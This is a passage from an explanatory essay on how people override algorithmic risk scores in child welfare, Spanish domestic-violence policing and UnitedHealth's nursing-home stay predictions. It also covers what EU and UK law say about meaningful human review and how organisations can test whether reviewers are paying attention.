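| Score of 11 to 15 | The same score or a lower one | about 30% |

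Workers overrode 34 percent of the mandatory labels they saw, so needing a supervisor's approval was no great obstacle, as in Nebraska's juvenile detention system. They overrode 43 percent of the wrong labels. The paper gives no separate rate for correct labels, but one can be estimated from its other figures. Workers investigated 71 percent of the reports that deserved a label, and the rate was about the same whatever score they saw. If it also holds for the reports that correctly received a label, workers overrode about 29 percent of correct labels, a little over a third of all labels were wrong, and override precision was about 45 percent.

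By this estimate, call workers were only modestly more likely to reject wrong labels than right ones. The used-car buyers in the first section did about as well. The comparison is a little unfair to the call workers, because many wrong labels were probably close to the right ones, and a worker would be unlikely to notice that a removal score of 18 should have been 17. "Wrong" here means only that the tool would have shown something else if it had worked properly. A correctly calculated score can still misstate a family's risk, so some overrides of correct labels may have been good decisions.

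Workers handled scores that were too low much better than scores that were too high. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated the underestimated ones about twice as often as the rest. Reports that deserved a mandatory label were just as likely to be investigated even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low. When the score was too high, workers showed clear signs of correcting the error only at the top of the scale.

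The investigators' findings support the workers' judgement. Among investigated reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county went on to provide services in more than half of the cases where the score was too low and in 15 percent of the others. This comparison covers only investigated families, so it misses any children whose reports the workers were wrong not to investigate.

### What the workers could see

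Call workers knew what the caller had said, which the tool did not use. They could also look up the family's records, which were correct even when the tool had wrongly counted a zero. It is unusual for people to have an accurate copy of the data a model was supposed to use. The study is therefore good evidence that people can make up for faulty inputs when they have access to the originals, but weaker evidence that they could improve on a correctly calculated score.

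These workers had also learned to make decisions before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would read the raw records as well as they did. They are also unsure whether an explanation of each score would have helped. A worker who saw "earlier reports: 0" might have spotted the mistake, or might have trusted the summary and never opened the file.

Workers may instead have noticed few errors and given the score little weight. Someone who decides from the records will make decisions that fit the correct score better than the displayed one, without ever suspecting a fault. But workers cannot have ignored the tool completely. Among reports that deserved a mandatory label, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent after the tool arrived. The displayed score seemed to make no difference within this group, so the label probably doesn't explain the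 whole rise. Perhaps having a score at all prompted workers to study a family's history more closely, much as the slider may have prompted lenders to think harder about their customers.

The county investigated about 45 percent of reports both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it investigates as many as its staff can handle. If the number of investigators is fixed, requiring approval only for lenient decisions can leave other families without a visit, because each extra visit to a high-scoring family takes the place of another. Workers investigated fewer low- and moderate-risk reports once they had the tool. This shift seems to have been worthwhile on average, since the share of investigations that led to new services rose from 18 to 21 percent, and the share connected to a case already open rose from 19 to 23 percent.

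### Whether overrides narrowed racial gaps

Allegheny County has fixed the database fault, and in mid-2025 its website still described the tool as in use. A more lasting worry is that the tool learned from records that may reflect closer scrutiny of Black families. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues examined this in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022). According to *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), they found that decisions based on the tool's predictions were racially biased and that workers reduced the bias by overriding erroneous decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues had earlier found that workers investigated a slightly smaller share of Black children and a slightly larger share of white children after the tool was introduced, but the change was not significant.

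A narrower gap does not prove that workers judged well, because careless overrides also narrow gaps. Suppose a tool recommends investigating 60 percent of Black children and 40 percent of white children, and workers override a random quarter of its recommendations in both groups. They will investigate 55 percent of the Black children (three-quarters of the 60 percent, plus a quarter of the other 40 percent) and 45 percent of the white children. The gap falls from 20 percentage points to 10. To tell good overrides from random ones, a county would have to check, separately for each group, whether the families that workers added needed a visit more than those they removed.

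### A trial with no mandatory label

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial (n = 4,681) of a similar tool in another American county. Teams of about five social workers, led by a supervisor, met each weekday morning to decide which families to investigate. For a random set of families, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. They did not have to consult it, and no score required them to investigate.

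Children in the group with scores had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. The teams seem to have achieved this by choosing different families to investigate, since they did not investigate more families overall or more of the children with high scores. Notes of their discussions suggest that they chose differently by paying more attention, when they had the score, to things it left out, such as who lived in the home and what had recently changed there.

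Grimon and Mills suggest that workers were considering how much good a visit would do, whereas the tool predicted only how much danger a child was in. In an invented example, a child in one family has a 40 percent risk of serious harm, but investigators have already visited several times and another visit would lower the risk only to 38 percent. A child in a second family has a 15 percent risk, which a visit would lower to 5 percent. Visiting the second family would prevent five times as much harm, even though the score correctly ranks the first as riskier. In Allegheny County, a worker who chose the second family might need a supervisor's permission to pass over the first.

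Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had required an investigation whenever the score was above a certain level. The teams probably protected children better and treated groups more fairly than such a rule would have. This is an argument against making Allegheny's rule binding, but less clearly against the current rule, because the teams discussed every case with a supervisor present, which may have provided much the same check as an approval requirement. The comparison relies on estimates because legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. The tool's developers supported the study, but the injury figures came from hospital records, which the developers did not control.

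The trial found bias in both the workers and the tool. Without the score, teams investigated Black children much more often than other children with similar risk factors. With it, they investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low scorers, and the researchers found no clear increase in harm. This result is tentative because Black children made up only 4 percent of the sample. The workers seem to have protected Hispanic and low-income children from the more frequent investigations that would have resulted from following the algorithm alone.

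### VioGén: Spanish police may only raise the score

Spain has a firmer one-way limit on overrides. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police fill in a form, and a system called VioGén calculates the risk that he will attack her again. The risk level determines the protection the police must provide. The system dates from 2007, and by January 2025 officers had used it for more than 7.1 million assessments.

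The current rules, in the Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), let an officer raise the level after seeing signs of danger that the form does not cover, but give no power to lower it, even with a supervisor's approval. Descriptions of the older system also mention only a power to raise the score, but officers sometimes lowered it. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which the algorithm rated a woman's risk as "low" and officers recorded it as "not appreciated", the level below, without making further inquiries. In 2020 a Spanish court held the interior ministry liable for the poor protection she received.

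Officers rarely changed the result in either direction. Eticas' *Auditoría Externa de VioGén* (2022), an outside audit by a foundation that examines algorithms, says they left it unchanged in 95 percent of assessments. The figure comes from a 2014 study, so it is a poor guide to what officers do now. The audit also says that 95 percent of officers decided not to change the score, which is a different claim. If every officer changed one assessment in twenty, 95 percent of results would be unchanged even though every officer had changed some.

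Eticas takes the low rate as a sign that officers were deferring to the system. That may be right, but the rate could also be low because the algorithm was wrong about few women. Distinguishing between these explanations would require data on later attacks. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprinted New York Times investigation, reported that the government had not released comprehensive data on how well the system worked and had refused to let outsiders audit the algorithm.

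Allowing officers to raise a score may achieve little if a higher score creates more work. Under the protocol, police must reassess a woman at low risk within 60 or 90 days, depending on whether a court has ordered measures against the man. The deadline is a week for high risk and 72 hours for extreme risk. An officer with a full caseload therefore has a reason to leave a "low" score unchanged even when they doubt it. A police force that wants officers to raise more scores would have to provide enough staff to handle the extra work.

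Officers can also get round the ban on lowering a score, because they fill in the form themselves. The protocol lets them complete it as often as necessary before they send the case to court, for up to 72 hours, and only the last version goes into the police report. This lets officers replace answers of "not known" as they interview witnesses and learn more. But an officer who thinks "high" is excessive could also change a doubtful "yes" to "not known" and perhaps get "medium", much as a loan officer can enter income from a better month. Allegheny's workers have less opportunity to do this because their tool takes its inputs from county records. Spain could check for such changes, as a bank can, by comparing the first and last versions of each form.

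The replacement software, VioGén-2, was introduced in October 2024, and the new protocol followed in July 2025 (Spain's Ministry of Territorial Policy, 2025). The protocol abolished the "not appreciated" risk level, leaving low, medium, high and extreme. The Ministerio del Interior said the old name was misleading because some women at that level later suffered serious attacks. The change also means an officer can no longer record that a woman who has reported violence faces no appreciable risk.

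*Madrid pide revisar VioGén y sus algoritmos* (López Quiroga, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Madrid regional government asked for an urgent review of the new system because only 1 percent of active cases were rated high or extreme. The ratings may still be right, since few cases may be that dangerous at any one time. But if they are too low, officers have had the power to raise them all along and have not used it enough.

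RTVE's *Maslaska defiende que la violencia machista es una "realidad"* (2026) reports that on 1 December the acting interior minister announced a new version of the assessment, with indicators such as digital harassment and economic control. According to Borraz's *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* (2026), the next government will have to introduce it. If officers have been raising scores for women whose former partners harass them online, the new version should make some of those overrides unnecessary, and a fall in the override rate would then be a good sign.

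## Nursing-home stays at UnitedHealth: a reported limit of 1 percent

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over. More than half of those eligible choose Medicare Advantage, in which the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per member to cover their care. UnitedHealth Group owns the largest of these insurers. A member who breaks a hip or has a stroke may need weeks of rehabilitation in a nursing home after leaving hospital. The insurer can stop paying once it decides the member no longer needs skilled care, so it saves money when members go home sooner.

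UnitedHealth bought naviHealth in May 2020 to manage nursing-home stays. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of 6 million earlier patients, then estimates how long the patient will stay. A case manager enters the details and later either asks for more time or recommends that payment stop. One of naviHealth's doctors makes the final decision. If the predicted date is a recommendation to stop paying, every extension past it is an override. The company says the date is not a recommendation. A spokesman told KFF Health News that the predictions "are estimates only" and help families and nursing homes to plan.

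### What the target was

Most of the public evidence comes from Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, a medical news outlet, whose four articles from 2023 appear on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page. On 14 November 2023 they reported on internal naviHealth documents. One listed a case manager's performance goals for 2023, including a variance of "<1% overall" from the algorithm's estimated length of stay. The goal for 2022 had been less than 3 percent. A presentation to a larger group of staff also listed the 1 percent target and showed their monthly results. The staff met the target early in the year and missed it in the summer.

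The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together. Weissmann (2024), in *Attack of the Medicare Machines*, a podcast interview with Herman, gives the example of ten patients who are each allotted ten days by the algorithm. Together they could stay 103 days under the 2022 goal and 101 days under the 2023 goal. On this description, the target limited only how far the total could exceed the algorithm's allotment, so a case manager whose patients all left early would still meet it.

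The 2023 figure included "short stays", in which a patient soon returns to hospital or chooses to recover at home. The 2022 document did not mention them. If the earlier figure left them out, the new target tightened the limit less than it appears to, because each short stay lets other patients stay longer within the same target. A patient who returns to hospital on day 5 of a predicted 17-day stay would also improve the case manager's figure by 12 days.

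Former employees said they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her in spring 2023 for missing performance goals that included this one. She had also missed paperwork deadlines, which she blamed on her caseload, so her case does not show that naviHealth fired anyone for missing the target alone.

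In 2023 a naviHealth spokesperson told Ross and Herman that the 1 percent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several performance measures. The spokesperson said that supervisors would look more closely at the reasons if case managers missed the target, and that nobody would apply it to an individual patient's care. UnitedHealth said naviHealth did not give staff incentives to use a tool to deny care.

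The company's position in court is broader. Patients and their families are suing UnitedHealth, and their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) alleges in a single paragraph that the company set the 1 percent target and disciplined or fired staff who deviated from the algorithm. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the whole paragraph, without showing which part the company disputes. If it disputes that there was a target at all, that is hard to reconcile with what its spokesperson said in 2023.

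Majority staff of the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reviewed more than 280,000 pages from UnitedHealthcare and two other insurers for *Refusal of Recovery* (2024). But the report cites STAT for the performance goals, so it doesn't settle the matter.

### How tight 1 percent is

For a patient with a predicted stay of 17 days, 1 percent is about four hours, and the earlier 3 percent is about 12 hours. These are averages, since the case manager could give one patient more time if others used less. Ross and Herman watched one case manager who had 27 patients. If each had a predicted stay of 17 days, the total would be 459 days, and 1 percent of that would be about four and a half days for all 27.

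One patient with a complication could use up far more than that. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other providers, told the Senate about a patient with a predicted stay of 13.2 days whose doctors had prescribed intravenous medicine for another 16 days after that. To stay within 1 percent despite those 16 extra days, a case manager would need about 1,600 predicted days, or 94 patients with 17-day predictions who all left exactly on time.

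Even if the model's predictions were right on average, many case managers would exceed the limit by chance. Suppose that patients' real needs typically differ from the prediction by about six days in either direction. Across 27 patients, these differences partly cancel out, but the predicted total will still typically be off by about 31 days, and the limit allows only four and a half. A case manager who gave every patient exactly the time they needed would exceed the limit more than four times in ten. With 580 patients in a year, she would still have about a one in four chance of exceeding it. Across 100,000 patients, chance would hardly matter. A 1 percent target is therefore a poor measure of one person's work, though it may be a sensible way to check a company's overall forecast, which is how the spokesperson described it.

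The target also differs from an override rate because it counts days instead of decisions. A case manager who extends one stay in 27 by five days has an override rate of less than 4 percent, but she exceeds the limit. In a prison, a rate that low would raise the question of whether staff were using their judgement. Another case manager could extend 13 stays by five days each and end 13 others five days early. She would have overridden the algorithm for 26 of her 27 patients and have a variance of zero.

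### Penalties and reviews

An override band only prompts an investigation, which may find that the staff were right. But when the figure is part of a person's appraisal, every extra day counts against them, whether or not the patient needed it.

Suppose three case managers each have 459 predicted days and three patients who are still in the nursing home on their predicted date. The first extends all three stays by five days because none of the patients can get out of bed without help. The second also extends all three stays by five days, although the patients could safely go home. Both managers exceed their predicted total by 3.3 percent. The third manager's patients can't get out of bed, but the manager sends them home on time and is the only one to meet the target. A reviewer who read the files would approve of the first manager and question the other two.

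The two sides differ mainly on whether naviHealth's target worked as a penalty or as a trigger for review. The spokesperson described it as a trigger, but former case managers said supervisors asked them what they could have done to get a patient out on time, and did not accept that the patient was still too ill. Records of how often supervisors looked into a missed target and accepted the reasons would help settle this. But even a mild policy can act as a penalty if staff believe their jobs depend on meeting the target, and they may then stop asking for extensions. The case managers Ross and Herman interviewed said naviHealth refused most of the extensions they did request.

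There were reasonable grounds for some limit. For decades, nursing homes had made more money by keeping patients longer, sometimes billing Medicare for care that patients did not need. Most people would rather be at home, where they are also less likely to catch an infection. Several former employees found the algorithm useful and objected only to how managers applied it. In 2022 executives at Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns naviHealth, reported that it saved more than 20 percent on each episode of care, but that figure does not distinguish between cutting unnecessary days and cutting needed ones.

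Enforcing the prediction also removes the evidence that it is wrong. Suppose the algorithm predicts 17 days for 100 similar patients. Half are ready to leave after 14 days and half need 24, so the prediction is two days shorter than the average need of 19. If payment stops on day 17 and everyone still there goes home, the recorded stays are 14 and 17 days, an average of 15.5. An analyst who compares predictions with actual stays will conclude that the predictions are too long. If the company then updates the algorithm with these records, the next prediction will be 15.5 days, and the average stay will fall again.

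Nobody outside the company knows whether this has happened, because naviHealth has not fully disclosed where its data come from. Ziad Obermeyer, a physician who studies bias in algorithms, told Ross and Herman that people often leave nursing homes because they can't pay or their insurance has stopped, so past stays are a poor guide to what patients need. The company could test the algorithm better by recording who fell, returned to hospital or needed more care after going home. Staff said they did not always learn what happened to patients, and naviHealth could not cite a peer-reviewed study of the algorithm's accuracy.

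### Denials reversed on appeal

Appeals are another source of evidence, because someone outside the insurer reviews the decision. When UnitedHealth decides to stop payment, a patient can appeal to an independent contractor and eventually to a judge. The plaintiffs allege "upon information and belief" that more than 90 percent of denials are reversed, and on that basis they say the algorithm has a 90 percent error rate. The quoted phrase means that they believe the allegation but do not claim to know it first-hand. UnitedHealth denies the allegation.

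Even if the 90 percent figure is correct, it is not an error rate, because it covers only people who appealed. The complaint says that about 0.2 percent of people who are denied cover do so, but its source is a study of a different kind of insurance, the plans sold under the Affordable Care Act. If both numbers are right, 100,000 denials would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals. The share of wrong denials could then be anywhere from 0.18 percent, if every denial that wasn't appealed was correct, to 99.98 percent, if every one was wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but so are those with a persistent relative or a free lawyer. The 90 percent figure also leaves out predictions that never led to a denial.

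Better evidence suggests that many denials were wrong. Ross and Herman report from federal records that insurers or independent reviewers eventually overturn most denials of nursing-home care. In January 2023 UnitedHealthcare staff discussed "a high level of appeals and appeal overturn rates" for rehabilitation admissions, according to an email that the Senate subcommittee obtained. Across all Medicare Advantage plans, appeals against decisions to end rehabilitation rose from about 96,000 in 2020 to more than 227,000 in 2022, although membership also grew.

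A reversal rate counts denials and does not show whether a patient could stay, which is what matters to the patient. Gary Bent, a retired physics professor recovering from brain surgery, won two appeals in July 2022. A third denial came a few days later, and he lost. He went home with a fever and was soon back in hospital with meningitis. Two of his three denials were reversed, which would suggest a system that corrects its mistakes, even though he had to leave. A former case manager said her supervisor told her to request new medical records as soon as a patient won an appeal, so that the review could start again. The company said a repeat denial may follow a change in the patient's situation or a disagreement with the reviewer.

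Managers also tracked appeals against each case manager's decisions, and Lynch said her supervisor told her she had too many. UnitedHealthcare staff discussed using machine learning to flag cases likely to end in an appeal, so that they could make the right decision earlier. If an insurer took more care only with those cases, its reversal rate would fall, but patients who never appeal would be no better off.

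The Senate subcommittee found that UnitedHealthcare refused 1.4 percent of requests for admission to a nursing home in 2019 and 12.6 percent in 2022, the first full year in which naviHealth handled them. These figures cover admissions, so they are not evidence about the 1 percent target, and the company told the subcommittee that nH Predict did not make the decisions. The rise is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that reviewers became too strict or that they had been too lenient before.

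### Medicare's rules and the Lokken lawsuit

Since January 2024, Medicare has required these insurers to decide whether care is necessary based on the individual patient's circumstances, not on an algorithm that ignores them. Insurers may use software to help predict the length of a stay, but they may not end a stay on the prediction alone, and a qualified clinician must reassess the patient first.

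The rule would forbid a denial that simply copied the predicted date. It is less clear how the rule applies to a doctor who reads the file knowing the date, or a case manager who does not ask for more time because of a target. The Senate subcommittee criticised Medicare for not explaining how insurers should keep a prediction from influencing the person who reviews the case. It recommended that insurers' internal committees write rules to prevent such influence. Medicare began auditing compliance in 2024, but the subcommittee doubted that auditors would find many wrongful denials, because the criteria for rehabilitation are so open to interpretation.

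Some states require a clinician to decide. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in effect since January 2025, allows only a physician or another qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary. Federal law overrides most state regulation of Medicare Advantage, so such laws mainly help people with other insurance. They would also have changed little at naviHealth, where a doctor already made the final decision. According to staff messages from 2021, a supervisor admitted that one of these doctors was not necessarily reading everything the case managers wrote. The company said it was unaware of such complaints and trained its doctors to read all the documents. Requiring a clinician to decide does not ensure that the clinician has the time, information or freedom to disagree.

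The lawsuit, *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, began in November 2023. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith (Becker's Payer Issues, *Judge allows lawsuit over UnitedHealth Medicare Advantage AI denials to move forward*). The contract claim is narrower than the public argument about AI because, as Chipman and Graham (2026) explain in *AI in insurance coverage decisions*, the plaintiffs rely on plan documents stating that clinicians would make coverage decisions. The court may therefore have to consider whether naviHealth's doctors actually made those decisions, but it need not rule on how closely an insurer may require its staff to follow a prediction.

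In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records, including any that show whether the company designed the tool to override doctors' judgement, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. By September the two sides still disputed the basic facts, and the court had not decided whether the plaintiffs could sue on behalf of other patients.

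## Laws on human review: is there a minimum rate of disagreement?

Medicare requires insurers to consider each patient's circumstances but does not say how often their reviewers should disagree with an algorithm. European and British data-protection laws focus more on what the reviewer does, but they set no minimum override rate either. Regulators there ask whether the reviewer could have changed the decision and properly considered doing so.

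### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. A company may make them only in certain cases, such as with the person's explicit consent. The restriction does not apply if a human plays a meaningful part, so a company might try to avoid it by adding a reviewer who approves everything. EU guidelines, quoted in the Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), forbid "fabricating human involvement" and require oversight that is more than "a token gesture".

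In a 2019 blog post summarising British and European guidance, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) said that reviewers need the "authority and competence" to go against a recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it. This guidance sets no minimum rate of disagreement. The word "routinely" comes closest, but it describes how reviewers work. A loan officer who reads 500 files carefully and agrees with the model every time is not applying its advice routinely, while one who overrides 5 percent of recommendations without opening a file has done no real review.

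In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied Article 22 to scores that one company calculates and another uses. SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, had supplied a lender with a poor score for a woman, and the lender refused her a loan. SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score nearly always led to refusal. The rarity of loans to applicants with poor scores was therefore part of the evidence, but the Court of Justice did not say what percentage of such applicants lenders would have had to approve to change the result.

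The judgment alarmed public bodies in the Netherlands, where junior finance ministers questioned whether the tax authority's profiling was lawful. Breaking the rule can also be expensive. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act separately requires human oversight of high-risk systems to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". It covers automation bias and the power to override the system, but sets no minimum rate of disagreement. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, argues that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act does enough about the quality of oversight.

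### The UK's new test

The UK has replaced its version of Article 22. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Most of the Act's data-protection reforms took effect on 5 February 2026, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). The Act sets no minimum rate of disagreement, but ministers can specify by regulation which cases count as meaningful involvement, and could presumably use that power to set one.

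A company that fails the test can still automate most decisions. It has to tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The ICO calls this a change "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards" (quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance*). Companies now have less reason to employ a token reviewer, because they can admit that a decision is automated and offer the safeguards instead. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

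The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), calls for meaningful review of every decision before it takes effect. Under the draft, ad hoc spot checks are not enough because they would leave some people's cases unchecked. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions in September, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). On 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final guidance as forthcoming, and Arnold & Porter do not expect a statutory code to take effect until 2027.

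The case-by-case approach matters most in hiring. The regulator spoke to more than 30 employers, most of whom believed their software only supported human decisions. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who studies the applicants marked green and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator regards these rejections as solely automated, even though a person clicked the button. An employer could therefore have an ordinary override rate overall and still be making solely automated decisions about most of the people it turns down.

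### Authority, competence, time and information

The ICO wants reviewers to have "discretion and authority to alter the decision", but formal authority may make little difference if people are afraid to use it. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the group but rarely did. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data. The Dutch regulator adds that a trainer warned advisers that the ministry would check any changes and they would "have to explain themselves".

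The ICO describes competent reviewers as "suitably trained and qualified", which includes understanding the system's limits. The Dutch regulator would also ask whether reviewers could make the decision without the algorithm. California's privacy agency adopted rules on automated decisions in July 2025, according to Sourcepoint, a privacy software company. Under those rules, human involvement requires someone who can interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision.

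Nobody has set a minimum review time. The Dutch regulator says there is "no ideal time unit", because decisions with serious consequences need longer than trivial ones, and it warns against daily quotas. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which matched tax and welfare records to demand repayments from benefit recipients, shows the risk of such targets. Staff were formally responsible for checking the debt notices, but their performance targets rewarded volume, and the EDPS reports that many processed notices without a proper review.

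Reviewers also need information that the algorithm lacks or may have misread. The Dutch regulator gives the example of software that flags a warehouse worker for arriving late on the day of a dental appointment. But the system's own explanations can make a review worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. When the software recommended the wrong drug and gave a short, easily understood explanation, the clinicians' choices became less accurate.

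These tests mostly concern the conditions of a review rather than its results. Angelova and colleagues studied bail judges who had both authority and information, and most did worse than the score. The EDPS considers oversight meaningful only if it improves the quality of decisions, a stricter test that many of those judges would fail. But the EDPS says its paper offers no legal interpretation.

### What a rate near zero leaves open

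A very low override rate may mean that the model is accurate, that staff are inattentive or, as in Poland, that staff see mistakes but are afraid to correct them. Checking the overrides does not show which explanation is right. Suppose two organisations each receive 10,000 recommendations and override 100 of them.

| | Accurate model | Poor model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
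| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides of wrong recommendations | 80 | 80 |
| Wrong recommendations that staff followed | 20 | 920 |

Both organisations have an override rate of 1 percent and an override precision of 80 percent. But staff at the first catch 80 percent of the model's mistakes, while staff at the second catch 8 percent.

Regulators who recommend counting overrides generally treat the count as a reason to look further. The Dutch regulator calls it a "starting point for further investigation". Similarly, the EDPS says of the VioGén audit that Spanish officers' high agreement with the risk score may reflect trust in the tool but raises questions about whether they were using their own judgement.

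The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) lists override frequency as a possible performance measure but sets no target. Its only percentage, 10 percent, is an example of the share of decision logs to audit, though a reader could mistake it for a recommended override rate. The checklist also warns that a system needing frequent human intervention is unfit for use, which in effect sets an upper limit on overrides, but it doesn't give a number.

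Some compliance guides give specific figures. Besides ThinkTech's warning level of 5 percent, other advice to companies treats a 99.8 percent approval rate as effectively automation. These figures may be useful prompts for a review, but the research described in earlier sections does not support a general minimum. German radiologists rarely overrode the AI's "normal" tags, and few of those overrides found cancer. In the heart-sound experiment, however, a disagreement rate of 58 percent was far too low when the AI was always wrong.

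### Ways to tell agreement from inattention

Review time is the easiest evidence to collect. If someone approves a 20-page file in three seconds, they have not read it. A long review proves much less, since the reviewer may have been doing something else, and staff who know that managers measure time can leave files open. Dell'Acqua's recruiters took longer over each application when they had a weaker AI, but there was only limited evidence that they made better decisions. Managers can use time records, like the cursor records of the radiologists who read lung scans, to detect skipped reviews but not to judge the quality of the others.

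A second method is to record what people think before they see the AI's answer. The Dutch regulator suggests having reviewers make several decisions first and then comparing them with the algorithm's output. If a loan officer agrees with 80 percent of the recommendations she hasn't seen and 99 percent of those she has, the AI is changing about a fifth of her decisions. The Dane County bail trial allowed the same comparison by withholding the score at random, and it showed that in most cases where the judge agreed with the score, the judge would have made the same decision without it.

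Such a comparison measures influence, which may be good or bad. It is less clear that committing to an answer first makes people better reviewers. The EDPS says it can reduce automation bias in non-urgent work, but it brought no overall benefit in the heart-sound experiment.

An organisation can also give a sample of files to a second reviewer. The EDPS distinguishes a sequential check, in which the second person sees the first decision, from a parallel one, in which two people judge independently. The parallel check tests attention better because the second reviewer cannot defer to the first. The organisation should also hide the AI's recommendation, or both reviewers may defer to it. Second reviews of overridden drug alerts found poor decisions that could not be detected from the override rate. To test attention, the sample must also include cases where the reviewer followed the recommendation.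 Even then, two careful reviewers may miss the same error.

### Planted cases

An organisation can test its reviewers most directly by planting recommendations it knows are wrong and counting how many they catch. The Dutch regulator calls this "mystery shopping". Security screening has an established version called Threat Image Projection, which inserts fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable times and immediately tells screeners whether they caught or missed one. The EDPS recommends the technique for keeping people alert but gives no figures for how much it improves detection.

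Planted cases can distinguish the two organisations in the table. Staff at the first would catch about 80 of 100 planted errors, and staff at the second about 8. The second organisation also knows from checking its overrides that staff caught 80 real errors. If those were 8 percent of the model's errors, the model made about 1,000. A planted test can therefore show both how attentive the staff are and how many errors the model makes, even when the override rate is tiny.

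This works only if the planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones. If staff catch 80 percent of planted typing mistakes but only 8 percent of the model's real errors, the second organisation will conclude that its model made 100 errors when it made 1,000. Small tests are also unreliable for judging individuals. Someone who catches 60 percent of errors on average could easily catch anywhere from 8 to 16 on a test with 20 planted errors.

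Researchers studying faulty scores at Allegheny County's child-abuse hotline could see that call workers handled underestimates better than overestimates, which the override rate alone would not have shown. This is the best evidence that known errors can be used to measure how well people review a recommender's output. The study does not show whether regularly planting errors would have made the workers more attentive.

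An organisation also has to keep planted errors from harming anyone. The EDPS checklist recommends them only where they will not affect individuals or operators' performance, so a hospital could use old scans but should not put a false result in a current patient's file. The Dutch regulator proposes a related technique, which is to mix some randomly chosen people's cases with those the algorithm flagged. Suppose a fraud team receives 100 flagged claims and 20 random ones, all presented as flagged. If it opens investigations into 90 of the flagged claims and 18 of the random ones, or 90% of each group, it is probably responding to the flag and not the evidence. The 18 people may have done nothing to deserve an investigation, so the organisation should stop the exercise before anyone contacts them.

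Testing reviewers can discourage disagreement. The Dutch regulator warns that monitoring may make reviewers less willing to question the algorithm, and says they should be free to make mistakes without punishment. An organisation that wants honest results would do better to use planted cases to train reviewers and judge its system than to set reviewers' bonuses.

### Green's objection

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that human review can make a poor system look legitimate. An agency can buy a faulty algorithm, promise that officials will check its decisions, and so avoid showing that the algorithm is good enough to use. The officials cannot reliably find the faults, but the promise reassures the public. According to the Dutch regulator, Green and another researcher, Ben Wagner,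 also warned in 2024 that reviewers may be blamed for harm caused by the algorithm's design or by the decision to use it.

The EDPS gives the example of IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and sometimes proposed unsafe or incorrect ones. Its providers relied on oncologists to catch the mistakes, but many doctors lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so. The EDPS also describes a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. They were no more likely to follow recommendations from an AI designed to be fair than from one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

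Removing the reviewers, however, would not repair the algorithm. Allegheny's call workers investigated many families whose scores were wrongly low, and a rule that followed the displayed score would have missed some of them. Green's argument is strongest against treating review as a substitute for testing. The EDPS largely agrees with him on this point, saying that oversight is one of several safeguards and cannot make up for a defective system.

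Even good overrides can support Green's point if nobody learns from them. When nurses at Southern Health override the software's fever threshold for elderly patients, each patient benefits, but the fault remains until someone changes the software. The EDPS describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that would require the organisation to justify using the system at all and to publish the results of tests of its human oversight. A public agency that promises human review could then be asked what share of known errors its reviewers catch, a figure that would be much harder to fake than an override rate.

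## Should AI assistants be trained to invite disagreement?

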